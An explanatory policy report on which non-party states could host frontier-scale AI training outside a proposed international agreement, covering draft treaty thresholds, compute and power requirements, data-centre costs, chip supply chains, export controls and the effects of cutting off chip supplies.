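# Which states could host frontier-scale AI training outside an international agreement

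## What it means to host training outside an agreement

Frontier-scale training means training an AI model with about as much computation as the largest training runs at the time. Some researchers think the resulting models could become dangerous on a very large scale, and have proposed that states agree to limit such training. An agreement would bind only the states that joined it, so a company or government that wanted to continue could look for a country that had stayed out.

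No agreement of this kind exists. The United States and China agreed to two steps on AI in 2026, but neither limits training. In September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

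The rules that a host would help someone escape therefore exist only in proposals, two of which cover outside states in some detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a looser arrangement, the Secure Chips Agreement, and uses the term "compute haven" ("compute" means computing power) for a country that sets itself up outside the agreement.

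A party is a state that has joined an agreement, and a non-party is one that never joined or has withdrawn. The host state is the state where the training computers are located, whoever owns or runs them. A haven is a non-party that hosts training the agreement would forbid or restrict.

### Why agreements count chips and operations

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of numbers called weights. A leading model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training sets their values. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction of the next word is from the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further to adapt it to particular tasks, which is called post-training.

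The computation used in training is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100 is an AI chip, a processor specialised for training and running AI models, and it performs up to 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a single chip would need 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest training runs now use many times more than that. Developers therefore divide a run among thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, which is easiest over short distances, so developers usually put them in a single data centre with enough electricity and cooling for all of them.

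That data centre can be far from the people who will use the model. Running a finished model involves constantly exchanging data with its users, which favours a site near them. Training doesn't involve this exchange, as *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) points out in a discussion of whether developers might train in the global south. The same paper found that companies had so far preferred to train close to their main offices, but they could choose to train elsewhere.

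Scher and colleagues would prefer an agreement that limits what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they use the number of operations as a proxy. Counting operations also ties the rule to AI chips, which are physical, expensive and come from a handful of companies, whereas software is easy to copy and move. Scher and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. With 1,000 the outcome is unclear, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult.

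The proxy weakens with time because algorithms improve. The MIRI draft cites a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. This is why the draft restricts research on training methods as well as training itself, and why a country too small to host a dangerous run now might be able to host one later.

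### What a haven would be escaping

The MIRI draft has the United States and China at its core. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the text as a bilateral agreement for other nations to join later. A sister draft from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same numerical limits but a council of fifteen states. The limits are these, with capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one H100 that makes it possible to add up different chips:

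| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Post-training an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
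| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the sixteen-chip limit by accident. The chip limit also fits the limits on operations. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could break the reporting rule quite easily but would have trouble breaking the ban.

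The threshold for banned training in the MIRI draft is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the threshold. On their assumptions about speed, a thousand H100s would cross the threshold in about twelve days. A country could therefore become a haven under the draft with a fairly modest data centre, but far fewer countries could host frontier-scale training.

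Belfield bases the proposal on the nuclear system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with the agency's safeguards. Similarly, an international AI agency would set safeguards for frontier training, and the parties would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met them. Frontier training would continue, but developers would notify their governments of large runs, assess the risks, guard the model against theft and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might eventually require approval before a run. Belfield sets no FLOP ceiling, but notes that by 2024 10²⁶ FLOP had become the standard threshold for additional scrutiny, and that it was meant to rise.

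The two schemes would give developers different reasons to leave. Under the MIRI draft, no company could lawfully train a new frontier model in any member state, so it would have to do so in a state outside the agreement. Under Belfield's scheme, a company could train at home if it accepted supervision. Moving would give it secrecy, speed or lower costs, but it would lose access to new chips. A state outside the agreement would therefore probably attract more developers under the MIRI draft, which is stricter.

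### What the proposals fear from outsiders

Belfield sees two ways a haven could hurt the parties to an agreement. Unsafe or poorly guarded models from the haven could damage them directly, and firms there would escape the costs that regulation imposes on their competitors. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that could resent the restrictions.

MIRI starts from the starker premise that superintelligence, AI substantially better than people at every kind of thinking, would kill everyone no matter who built it. A single haven could then defeat the whole agreement. In a post answering the objection that other countries would carry on, MIRI adds several lesser dangers. Parties might secretly move their own research to a non-party. Few people know how to advance frontier AI, so even a handful of them moving abroad would help a foreign project a good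 deal. If a haven seemed close to success and the parties doubted that they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. Monitoring even a harmless non-party costs money, which could deter small states from joining. Research in a haven could also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, though MIRI expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel the parties' advantage this way.

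Scher and colleagues guess that a Chinese company would catch up around six months after a halt by the United States alone, and that a US-Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. They base this on a comparison of existing models, so the second estimate does not account for how a country would fare once the parties had stopped selling it chips.

### Who is inside

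Most of this literature assumes that the likely parties to an agreement are the United States, China, and the US allies that make chips and chipmaking tools, above all Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on how the United States and China would check on each other. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, while some states with much less but non-negligible capability stay out. Belfield is the exception, and thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely.

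Smaller countries matter as hosts only once the United States and China have both stopped frontier-scale training, so the assumption from here on is that both are parties to the agreement. If China were outside it, there would be little point in searching for a haven elsewhere. Chinese models trail American ones by around seven months on the estimate that Finke uses, and China's industry makes AI chips that it could use at home or sell to other non-parties. If the United States were outside, the agreement would lack the leading developer of AI and the home of the companies that design most AI chips.

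### Staying out and withdrawing

A country that never joins keeps the chips it already has and doesn't have to accept inspections, but members can deny it new chips from the start. A country that joins and later withdraws may be far better equipped, because the MIRI draft includes a presumption of approval for chip sales between members. MIRI expects members to hold most of the world's AI hardware, so it regards withdrawing states as an outsized risk.

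The draft's terms for leaving are harsh. A state must give twelve months' notice and, within that time, hand over or disable every cluster above the sixteen-chip ceiling, along with any equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it remains exposed, like any other non-party, to what the draft calls Protective Actions. These can include cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the facilities. A government determined to train a frontier model probably would not honour the exit terms, since it would have good reason to keep its chips and leave without notice. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

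Finke recommends a notice period of only four months because of a different danger. A non-party that had been far behind might acquire enough chips to train at the agreed limit and begin building a data centre. The parties would want to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Finke adds that a non-party with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which under the law of treaties can justify leaving even an agreement with no exit clause. An agreement could therefore collapse because of a haven that had not yet trained any models.

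### Tenants, owners and users

The simplest tenant for a host state's data centre is a domestic company or laboratory. It answers to no foreign government, but it can use only the resources the country has or can buy.

A foreign company might also move its training to the host state. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using the owners of large data centres as a kind of regulator, distinguishes companies that relocate their business to a country with laxer rules from those that move only their workloads, running the computation abroad while their staff stay at home. A company that relocates brings engineers and methods that the host may lack. But if its home state is a party to an agreement like the MIRI draft, a ban on assisting prohibited research would still apply to its staff abroad, and MIRI wants them to know that they risk arrest. If a company moves only its workloads,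 its staff remain within reach of the police at home.

A party to the agreement that wanted to cheat might also pay for training in a country that admits no inspectors, and deny any involvement. It could supply money, engineers and possibly chips, leaving the host to provide little beyond a site, electricity and secrecy. Even quite a weak country could therefore host the training if a strong state were behind it.

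A host state has power over the machines on its soil, whoever the tenant is. It can inspect the building, cut the electricity or seize the chips. But it doesn't necessarily own them, since a foreign cloud company may own every chip in the building and rent them to customers on other continents. Training a frontier model also requires engineers, software and data, so a government can count a huge data centre among its national assets and still have nobody who could use it for a frontier run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the location and ownership of large concentrations of chips "can only tell a regulator so much" about their use.

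Scher and colleagues describe a case in which a company in one country hires an employee in another, who remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft agreement would require each party to prevent any part of banned research that takes place within its jurisdiction. If only the country with the chips had stayed out of the agreement, the other two would have to stop the company and the employee. That country would still have its data centre, but it would need its own engineers to train a model there.

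## What a frontier training run needs

The largest training run with a published estimate produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for the run. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the AI industry, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

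Some leading models use far less compute. Anthropic's chief science officer says that most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more.

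### From operations to days

The length of a run depends on how many chips the developer has:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its top speed. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for results from other chips. The last number is the number of seconds in a day.

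Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish a run of that size in about 145 days. A cluster of 10,000 would take four years, and the sixteen chips that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep without monitoring would take about 2,500 years. Even at the faster 8-bit speed that Scher and colleagues assumed, the sixteen chips would need a thousand years.

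The formula also shows that the FLOP figure and chip count reported for GPT-6 Astra are roughly consistent. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. They were Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, each worth about two and a half H100s. At 40% utilisation, 250,000 H100-equivalents need about 116 days for 10²⁷ FLOP, which is an ordinary length for a large run. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites.

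A state with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point, because a developer who starts later has better methods and often better chips, and can overtake one who started early. Epoch AI has used trends in algorithms, hardware prices and training budgets to estimate how long a run can sensibly last. Suppose that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, the trend that the MIRI draft cites. A state with 10,000 chips that would need four years for a run could instead wait a year, train for sixteen months and finish twenty months sooner. An agreement that slowed research would reduce the gain from waiting, and a patient government might then accept a run of two or three years, which no company would consider today.

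### Power and money

The best public evidence on the cost of such a cluster comes from Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated the data centre's computing capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, its IT power at 946 MW and its capital cost at $35.8 billion. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. These estimates imply 0.85 kilowatts and about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

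At those rates, the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the example need about 85 MW of IT power and cost about $3.2 billion. Overhead adds 20% to 50% to the power, so the whole site would need about 100 to 130 MW. A cluster the size of the one behind GPT-6 Astra would need a little over 210 MW of IT power and cost about $8 billion.

Older chips need more electricity for the same work. OpenAI has disclosed the power of its whole chip fleet for several years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those disclosures into H100-equivalents. The fleet needed roughly 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 at the end of 2025. A haven that could no longer buy new chips would miss out on further gains in efficiency.

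### The largest sites

Epoch AI gives these figures for the largest data centres in late November 2026:

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

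All five are in the United States. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for a single run, it could repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra in about twenty days. But it shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a data centre may handle many jobs at once. The figures are estimates, mostly from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. About 80% of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

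Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 has kept to that trend since then. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028 on 1,632 MW, about half the power per H100-equivalent that Colossus 2 needs now.

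A company with enough money can build quickly. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025, next to an existing building. By 19 October, less than eight months later, the site had 278,000 H100-equivalents running, enough for a run like GPT-6 Astra's. It passed a million in June 2026. To get electricity in time, the company put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites generally go from empty land to operation in under two years.

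### What the final run leaves out

Epoch AI points out that published estimates of training computation usually cover only the final run. Before that run, a developer tests data, model designs and training settings in many smaller experiments. Some runs fail, and the developer has to restart or abandon them. Post-training adds to the total if the estimate excludes it, and Transformer reported in late 2025 that its cost was becoming comparable with that of the main run.

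Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. In 2024, most of that computing went into research and experiments. A haven that followed the same pattern would need more than twice the computation of the final run, so the 145-day example would take up the 100,000 chips for more than 290 days.

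The totals for whole companies are much larger. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI used about half of its capacity to run finished models for its customers. A government-funded haven could do without most of that half, but a company that had moved there to sell its models would still need it.

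These other uses also limit how much computing power a developer will commit to one run. In late 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible" and did not expect such a run before 2027. An OpenAI run came close to that size in 2026, after the company's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025.

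Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers need experiments to be sure of their methods before they pay for a large run. Grok 4 used more computation than any earlier known model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers blamed weaker algorithms. A haven with plenty of chips but a second-rate training method could also get disappointing results. It could run far fewer experiments if it recruited people who already knew what worked, so engineers can partly substitute for chips.

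### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Countries that hope to attract data centres often advertise their energy prices. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tests how much those prices matter. It models the finances of the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. The report describes 100 MW as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. That capacity is close to the 85 MW in the worked example.

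The model covers the cost of chips, construction, cooling, electrical equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The owner earns income by renting out Nvidia GB200 chips for an initial $10 an hour each, at 70% utilisation, and replaces them every four years. The model adds up twelve years of cash flow and a final resale value, and discounts later income by about 6% a year. For each country, it averages two cases. In the first, the owner waits for a grid connection. In the second, the owner starts earlier with on-site gas turbines or engines and connects to the grid later.

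A typical US site is worth about $10 billion over its life in this model. These changes would reduce its value:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Warm climate, so more cooling | $60 million |

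A year's delay costs more than a doubling of the price of electricity. At full capacity the site would bring in nearly $200 million a month, and the owner gets none of that until the building is finished. Electricity is a small expense compared with the chips. Computing equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the capital cost and sells for about the same price everywhere, so a country can offer savings only on the rest.

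Electricity would also be a small part of the cost of the 145-day run, so getting it free would hardly change the decision. With 40% overhead, the site would draw about 119 MW. At the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use for the United States, the electricity would cost around $31 million, or 1% of the $3.2 billion for the cluster. A tenant who rented the same capacity at $10 an hour per GB200 would pay about $1.4 billion.

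Time to power, measured from project approval to the first running chips, varies much more between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Most countries take between two and three years. Individual projects vary even more. OpenAI had 147 MW running in Abilene after thirteen months, while the US company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW site.

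Connecting a site to the grid is usually the slowest step. A new power source in the United States took five years on average to connect in 2023, and buyers in North America wait more than two years for a large transformer. Generating power on site from gas is faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow eighteen months for a US site with its own turbines and thirty for one that waits for a grid connection. But turbines are scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Sites that need gigawatts are also hard to run on turbines alone.

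The Emirates are quick partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Other governments with that kind of control could presumably do the same if they had spare electricity. So the quantity of electricity matters a great deal, even if its price does not. A typical nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt, less than Colossus 2 needs for its computers alone. A country with cheap gas but no spare generating capacity, or with a grid that takes years to extend, would be a poor host.

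The model is a less reliable guide to havens than to ordinary investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. Their estimate of 39 months for a grid connection in India, for example, rests mainly on two Colt projects. The timelines start only once a project has its main permits and a source of power, and end at first operation, about a year before the site reaches full capacity. The baseline also does not account for the war with Iran, which could slow construction in the Gulf.

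The ranking of countries is also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. A site in the Emirates is worth only 3.5% more than one in the United States. An extra year's delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, and India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. The model uses the same revenue for every country, but a 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the Emirates' advantage.

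The model's most doubtful assumption for a haven is that the owner is a large technology company that can finance the project from its own cash and buy Nvidia's chips at the usual price. A haven might be unable to buy the chips at all. It might also care little about profit, since a government that wanted the AI model for its own use could accept a loss. Delay would still hurt the haven if training continued elsewhere. At the present rate of growth, the record for computing capacity rises about sevenfold in the twenty months that separate the Emirates from Germany.

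### A fixed threshold or a moving frontier

A haven could aim at a fixed capability threshold, meaning some level of ability that the parties consider dangerous. Or it could try to keep up with the moving frontier, whatever the largest runs happen to be each year. The resources needed are very different. Here is what it would take to complete several final runs in 100 days, at 40% utilisation and the cost and power of Colossus 2:

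| Final run | FLOP | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 25 MW | $0.9 billion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 123 MW | $4.7 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 246 MW | $9.3 billion |
| The frontier a year later, after fivefold growth | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1,450,000 | 1,230 MW | $47 billion |

A fixed threshold for frontier-scale training soon comes within reach of many countries. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that one Microsoft site could already complete 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to match a given model's capabilities.

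The threshold might already be quite low. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a dangerous model, then 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the final training run in about 290 days. They would cost around $320 million and need less than 9 MW of power. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, since clusters too small to attract attention might soon be enough. Nesov answers that whether they would be depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities take. Nesov guesses that a model as strong as the first version of Fable would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP with the best methods of 2026, and that newer versions would need more.

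An agreement could also define its threshold by pretraining loss instead of operations. Kaplan (2026) discusses such limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. It helps forecast a model's strength, but it does not reflect what the model gains in post-training.

Keeping up as the frontier advances is much harder. A host that bought 290,000 H100-equivalents to match GPT-6 Astra would need 500 days to complete the next year's frontier run on those chips, and nearly seven years for the one after that, so it would have to keep buying chips on an enormous scale. Under an arrangement like Belfield's, where the parties keep training and outsiders get no new chips, a haven would fall behind within a year or two.

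Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, if the United States and China both stopped, the largest runs would grow only if the haven scaled them up. A cluster that matched GPT-6 Astra's would stay at the frontier for as long as its chips lasted and the agreement held. The stricter agreement, which already gives developers more reason to leave, would therefore also reduce what a haven had to provide.

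## How far a host depends on foreign chips and operators

Whether a state outside the agreement could get a frontier-scale cluster and run it without outside help depends on the companies that make AI chips and manage data centres. Nearly all of these companies are based in states likely to join the agreement.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, usually Nvidia's. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Another company builds the chips into servers. An operator then installs the servers in a data centre and runs it.

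| Step | Main companies | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China |
| Foundry | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC | Taiwan; South Korea; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron; CXMT | South Korea; United States; China |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Servers | HPE, Dell, Supermicro; Lenovo | United States; China |
| Operation | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |

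Every home country in the table is a likely party, and some steps depend on a single company. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at 92%, though the figure comes from studies published in 2021 and 2024. ASML makes almost all the lithography machines. They contain American components, so Washington can press the Dutch government to refuse an export licence. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers also need. Späth concludes that no state except the United States and China could realistically secure every layer for itself, however much it spent.

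Building a new chip industry is slow even for rich countries with experience. Japan has committed over $16 billion of public money to one company, Rapidus, which has yet to begin mass production of advanced chips. China has spent years trying to replace foreign lithography machines. Engineers in Shenzhen have built a copy of ASML's most advanced type of machine, but in June 2026 it was still unclear whether it fully worked. Epoch AI expects export controls to limit China's leading foundry, SMIC, to chips of roughly the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC makes chips with about twice as many transistors per square millimetre. A smaller country starting now would be very unlikely to make its own frontier chips within ten years.

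Ownership of the finished chips is nearly as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% or so is divided among all other countries, including likely parties to an agreement such as Japan and South Korea.

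Many governments are putting public money into "sovereign AI" projects to depend less on foreign technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, tracks 185 of them in an index last updated in August 2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of all infrastructure and model projects have a known US partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

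The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after CNAS first published its index in April, but governments have not necessarily found other suppliers. The entry for a planned supercomputer for health research in Galicia, for instance, lists only Spanish and European partners but does not specify the chips. One French public body owns part of the Adastra supercomputer and another hosts it, yet its chips come from AMD and its servers from HPE. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

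### Buying chips

Parties to the agreement could most easily stop a haven by blocking chip sales to it. A foreign buyer of advanced American chips may need an export licence, which the executive branch has the power to grant (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). An administration can therefore allow or block sales without waiting for Congress, and in July 2026 the US administration relaxed the rules for the United Arab Emirates.

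Congress may soon write stricter chip controls into law. In early December 2026, its leaders were preparing to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the package and none of the bills was law.

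The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least eighteen months. The MATCH Act would require US allies to follow Washington's export controls on chipmaking technology. The Chip Security Act addresses the diversion of chips from their approved destinations. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting diversion of exported chips, which could be a location check by electronic signal or a periodic audit. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence first.

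All three bills are aimed mainly at China. The AI Overwatch Act would fit poorly with an agreement that included China, since the MIRI draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. The Chip Security Act would be more useful against a haven because it would cover exports to any foreign country, so the parties might notice when chips went missing from a member's data centre.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, some of them probably via Malaysia. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing capacity, and more than twice what a developer would need to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in 100 days.

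A haven probably couldn't smuggle chips on that scale once an agreement was in force. The smugglers supplying China had a huge market with many buyers, and they drew on an open trade in which Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 alone. Under the MIRI draft, members would monitor their own clusters, and China would help look for missing chips. Smuggling seems more likely to work before an agreement starts, or under a looser arrangement like Belfield's, with large numbers of new chips still moving around the world.

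### Keeping chips running

A host that already has its chips needs much less from abroad, though some of the chips will fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. If each of these faults affected a different chip, about 9% of the chips would develop one within a year at that rate. Training was still productive more than 90% of the time because the software saved its progress regularly and restarted after each failure.

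The rate of permanent loss should be lower than 9%, since a restart or repair can clear some faults. But 54 days is a short period, and chips might fail more often as they age. The four-year replacement cycle in the Carnegie model assumes a commercial owner who can buy better chips. A haven that couldn't buy them would have good reason to keep its old chips until they broke.

The host could set aside some chips as spares from the start, or strip broken servers for parts. It would also need power supplies, network switches, cables and pumps, and the parties could try to block those too. According to Späth, US controls on chipmaking already cover spare parts and individual components as well as whole machines.

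Losing software updates would probably matter less at first. Installed drivers and training programs would keep working, but the host would have to find and fix bugs and security flaws itself. Foreign technicians might be harder to replace, particularly if the supplier had handled repairs under contract. A competent host could still train models for a few years, though chip utilisation would probably fall.

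### A host that is cut off

Suppose a non-party holds 250,000 H100-equivalents when the parties stop supplying it. That is about the size of the cluster behind GPT-6 Astra, and 17% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site according to Epoch AI's November figures.

The table's assumptions depend on the type of agreement. Under Belfield's scheme, the parties would go on building, so the table assumes that the largest site keeps doubling every seven months. For a freeze like the MIRI draft's, the table gives a range. The upper end assumes that the host loses no chips, and the lower end that it loses 9% of them a year while the parties replace any of theirs that fail.

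| Time since cut-off | Largest site if growth continues | Host's share if growth continues | Host's share under a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 million | 17% | 17% |
| One year | 4.8 million | 5% | 15–17% |
| Two years | 15.9 million | 1.6% | 14–17% |

Growth could be slower than this. The largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned data centres would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, while the seven-month trend implies about 5.3 million. At that slower pace, the host would still have nearly 7% of the largest site's capacity after thirteen months. But it would fall behind in either case, and its chips would become obsolete long before they wore out.

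Under a freeze, the host's share hardly falls, and it understates the host's position because the agreement would forbid training new models in the parties' largest data centres, though these might still run finished ones. The host's 250,000 H100-equivalents could then be the largest training cluster in use anywhere. If the host lost 9% of them every year for four years, it would still have about 171,000, enough to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in 170 days at 40% utilisation. The full cluster would take 116 days.

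Cutting off supplies would therefore do much less to enforce a freeze than to enforce an agreement that let training continue under supervision. Under a freeze, the number of chips a state already has when the agreement begins matters most. A government that expected a freeze and did not intend to join would have a strong incentive to stockpile chips beforehand, so prospective parties would have reason, well before signing, to restrict sales to countries that might not join.

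### Seizing a foreign-run data centre

A state that owns few chips may still have many on its territory. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns American policymakers about the power this gives the host. The host government may be able to order a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and moving a large data centre is so expensive that the host has leverage in any dispute. Google's philanthropic arm funds the project behind the paper.

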